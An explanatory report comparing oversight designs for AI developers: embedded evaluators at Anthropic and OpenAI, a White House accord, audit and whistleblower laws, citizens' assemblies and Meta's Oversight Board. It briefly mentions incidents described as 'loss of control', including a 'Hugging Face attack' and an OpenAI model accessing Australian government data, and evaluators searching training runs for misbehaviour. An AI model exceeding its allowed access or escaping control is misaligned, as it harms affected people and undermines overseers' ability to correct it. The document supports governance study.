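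Anthropic announced METR's new role on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Some of Apollo's terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published in his newsletter thezvi.

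| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Information that is impractical or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
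| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can say publicly when redactions have weakened a report. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee could therefore alert Apollo to a problem, but OpenAI could still make it hard for the public to learn what it was.

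METR also has an agreement with OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program offers far less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mowshowitz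 welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what it promised, but its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier whose evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval.

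METR and Apollo reportedly cannot stop a training run or a release, or dismiss a chief executive. Their reports could still provide evidence to people who can, such as Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee. This would help because the trustees and the committee depend heavily on the companies for information.

A small team may also miss a lot. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on. Six people, he argued, would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

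### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it covers all the main developers in this account except Microsoft and Amazon. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks:

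- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditor's and the team's reports.

The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord sets no common method for their tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can choose a lenient auditor or define the audit narrowly. OpenAI says its four embedded evaluators help it meet the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators with limited access may therefore count towards the commitment.

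In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. The White House said their board committees would "aim to" meet by 31 January 2027, and that the companies had promised minimum standards for internal controls by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Committee members will depend on whoever chooses the board for their seats. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg could vote out a member who backed an auditor against him. OpenAI already has a safety committee that can halt a release, which is more than the accord requires.

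The accord says only that it may make sense to turn these commitments into law "over time". Until then, it provides no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the company might face embarrassment or anger from the administration. The companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors usually may not agree to limit production, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

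### Laws on audits and whistleblowers

A company cannot legally abandon a required audit when it becomes inconvenient. Illinois now requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent evaluation. Audit laws matter most at founder-controlled companies, because Zuckerberg and Musk cannot use their votes to cancel a legal duty. Developers can still influence an audit if they choose and pay the auditor.

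Even a good auditor may not know what to look for unless employees speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders.

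As passed, California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law's list of who can receive protected reports does not include outside evaluators or journalists, and the law would not normally cover an employee in sales or a subcontracted data worker. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

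Adding accredited evaluators to that list would help both the evaluators and the employees who want to speak to them. OpenAI's approved contact lists would also be less of an obstacle, because the company could not lawfully punish someone for reporting a serious danger to an evaluator without permission. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, so a law could require evaluators to keep technical details confidential.

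Unlike whistleblowers and auditors, public officials can punish a developer. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control". He said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 such incidents. Better inspection would give officials like Bonta stronger evidence and might let them act sooner.

### Citizens' assemblies and Meta's Oversight Board

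A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen the subjects for such assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them.

AI developers have tried similar exercises on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one of their principles, on disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic decided what to ask the participants and which answers to use, and they could not vote on whether to release a dangerous model or who should run the company.

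*Shared Code* proposes evaluation juries for disputes about when a model's effects on society become unacceptable. Experts in the relevant fields would serve on the juries and score the severity of test results. The scores would be advisory, but a developer could give the juries a limited veto by promising in advance to delay any model that scored above a certain level.

Meta's Oversight Board already has some binding power. Meta created it to review decisions about what people can post on Facebook and Instagram, chose its first co-chairs and funds it through a trust. Its members are mostly lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians. When the board decides whether a post should stay up, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's recommendations on wider policy but does not have to follow them.

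In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but rejected its indefinite length, and Meta then set a two-year suspension. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily but could not reverse them. Meta can lose individual cases, but it still sets the rules that decide most of them. The board also has no power over Meta's AI releases or over whether Mark Zuckerberg keeps his job.

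The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a more democratic successor that would include members of the public. A binding version at an AI developer would need power over policies and releases, because rulings on individual chatbot answers would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### How the designs compare

The table shows how far each design would reach, judged by December 2026 standards. "Main beneficiaries" means the people whose interests the design is most likely to serve.

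| Design | Main beneficiaries | Power over leaders | Use at the main AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker directors | The developer's own staff | Usually a minority vote on dismissal | None |
| Public appointees | The public | A minority vote, or more if they are trustees at Anthropic | None |
| Safety committee of experts | People exposed to AI's risks | Recommendations to the board | OpenAI and Anthropic have safety committees, but not all members are AI experts |
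| Share with a veto | Whoever the holder favours | Can block listed decisions | None |
| Embedded evaluators and auditors | People exposed to AI's risks | None, but their findings can support action | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; auditors due at all six signatories |
| Whistleblower protection | The public and people exposed to AI's risks | None, but reports can lead to lawsuits | California law covers some employees |
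| Citizens' assembly | The public | None unless the company agrees to be bound | Small experiments |
| Oversight board | Users of a product | Can overrule some decisions | Meta, for posts |

Displaced workers and contracted data workers are missing from the second column. Public appointees or a citizens' assembly could represent these workers if a law or charter reserved places for them. Evaluators could also examine working conditions at subcontractors, but the assessments announced so far focus on the models.

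### Capture, expertise, speed and representation

Inspectors may become too close to the company they inspect. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it gains when Claude sells. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against such commercial ties. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined.

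Evaluators could avoid much of this if a public body chose them and paid them from a levy on developers. Some nonprofits are discussing pilots at Anthropic that they would fund themselves, which would also help, though Anthropic could still decide whom to admit. Rotating the individual evaluators at each company would make friendships less of a problem, but some of their knowledge would be lost.

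Members of the public and worker directors might also lack the expertise to judge a model, but Anthropic's own safety and risk committee had no AI researchers in October. Outsiders can ask experts to estimate a danger and then decide whether people should have to bear it. Requiring everyone to be an expert would make it harder to find people independent of the developers, because many of those who know most about AI safety, such as Paul Christiano, have worked for them.

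A stronger objection to assemblies and vetoes is that they are slow. A developer may release several models in a year, and an assembly can take months to answer a single question. If only one company had to wait, its competitors could overtake it. Assemblies would be better at setting limits in advance, such as how much risk to hospitals is tolerable. Evaluators could then check each model against those limits while it was still in training. A veto could lapse after 30 days unless its holder gave reasons for keeping it.

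The hardest problem is representing everyone at risk. A trade union mainly represents its members, and the US president would use a golden share on behalf of Americans. OpenAI's model accessed Australian government data, but Australians cannot vote in US federal or California elections. A group chosen by international lottery could include them, but a few hundred people cannot represent billions as elected representatives represent their voters.

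The existing overseers have an even weaker claim to represent the public than an assembly chosen by lottery would. The public had no part in choosing them, whereas a lottery would at least give a call-centre agent or a hospital patient the same chance of a place as anyone else.
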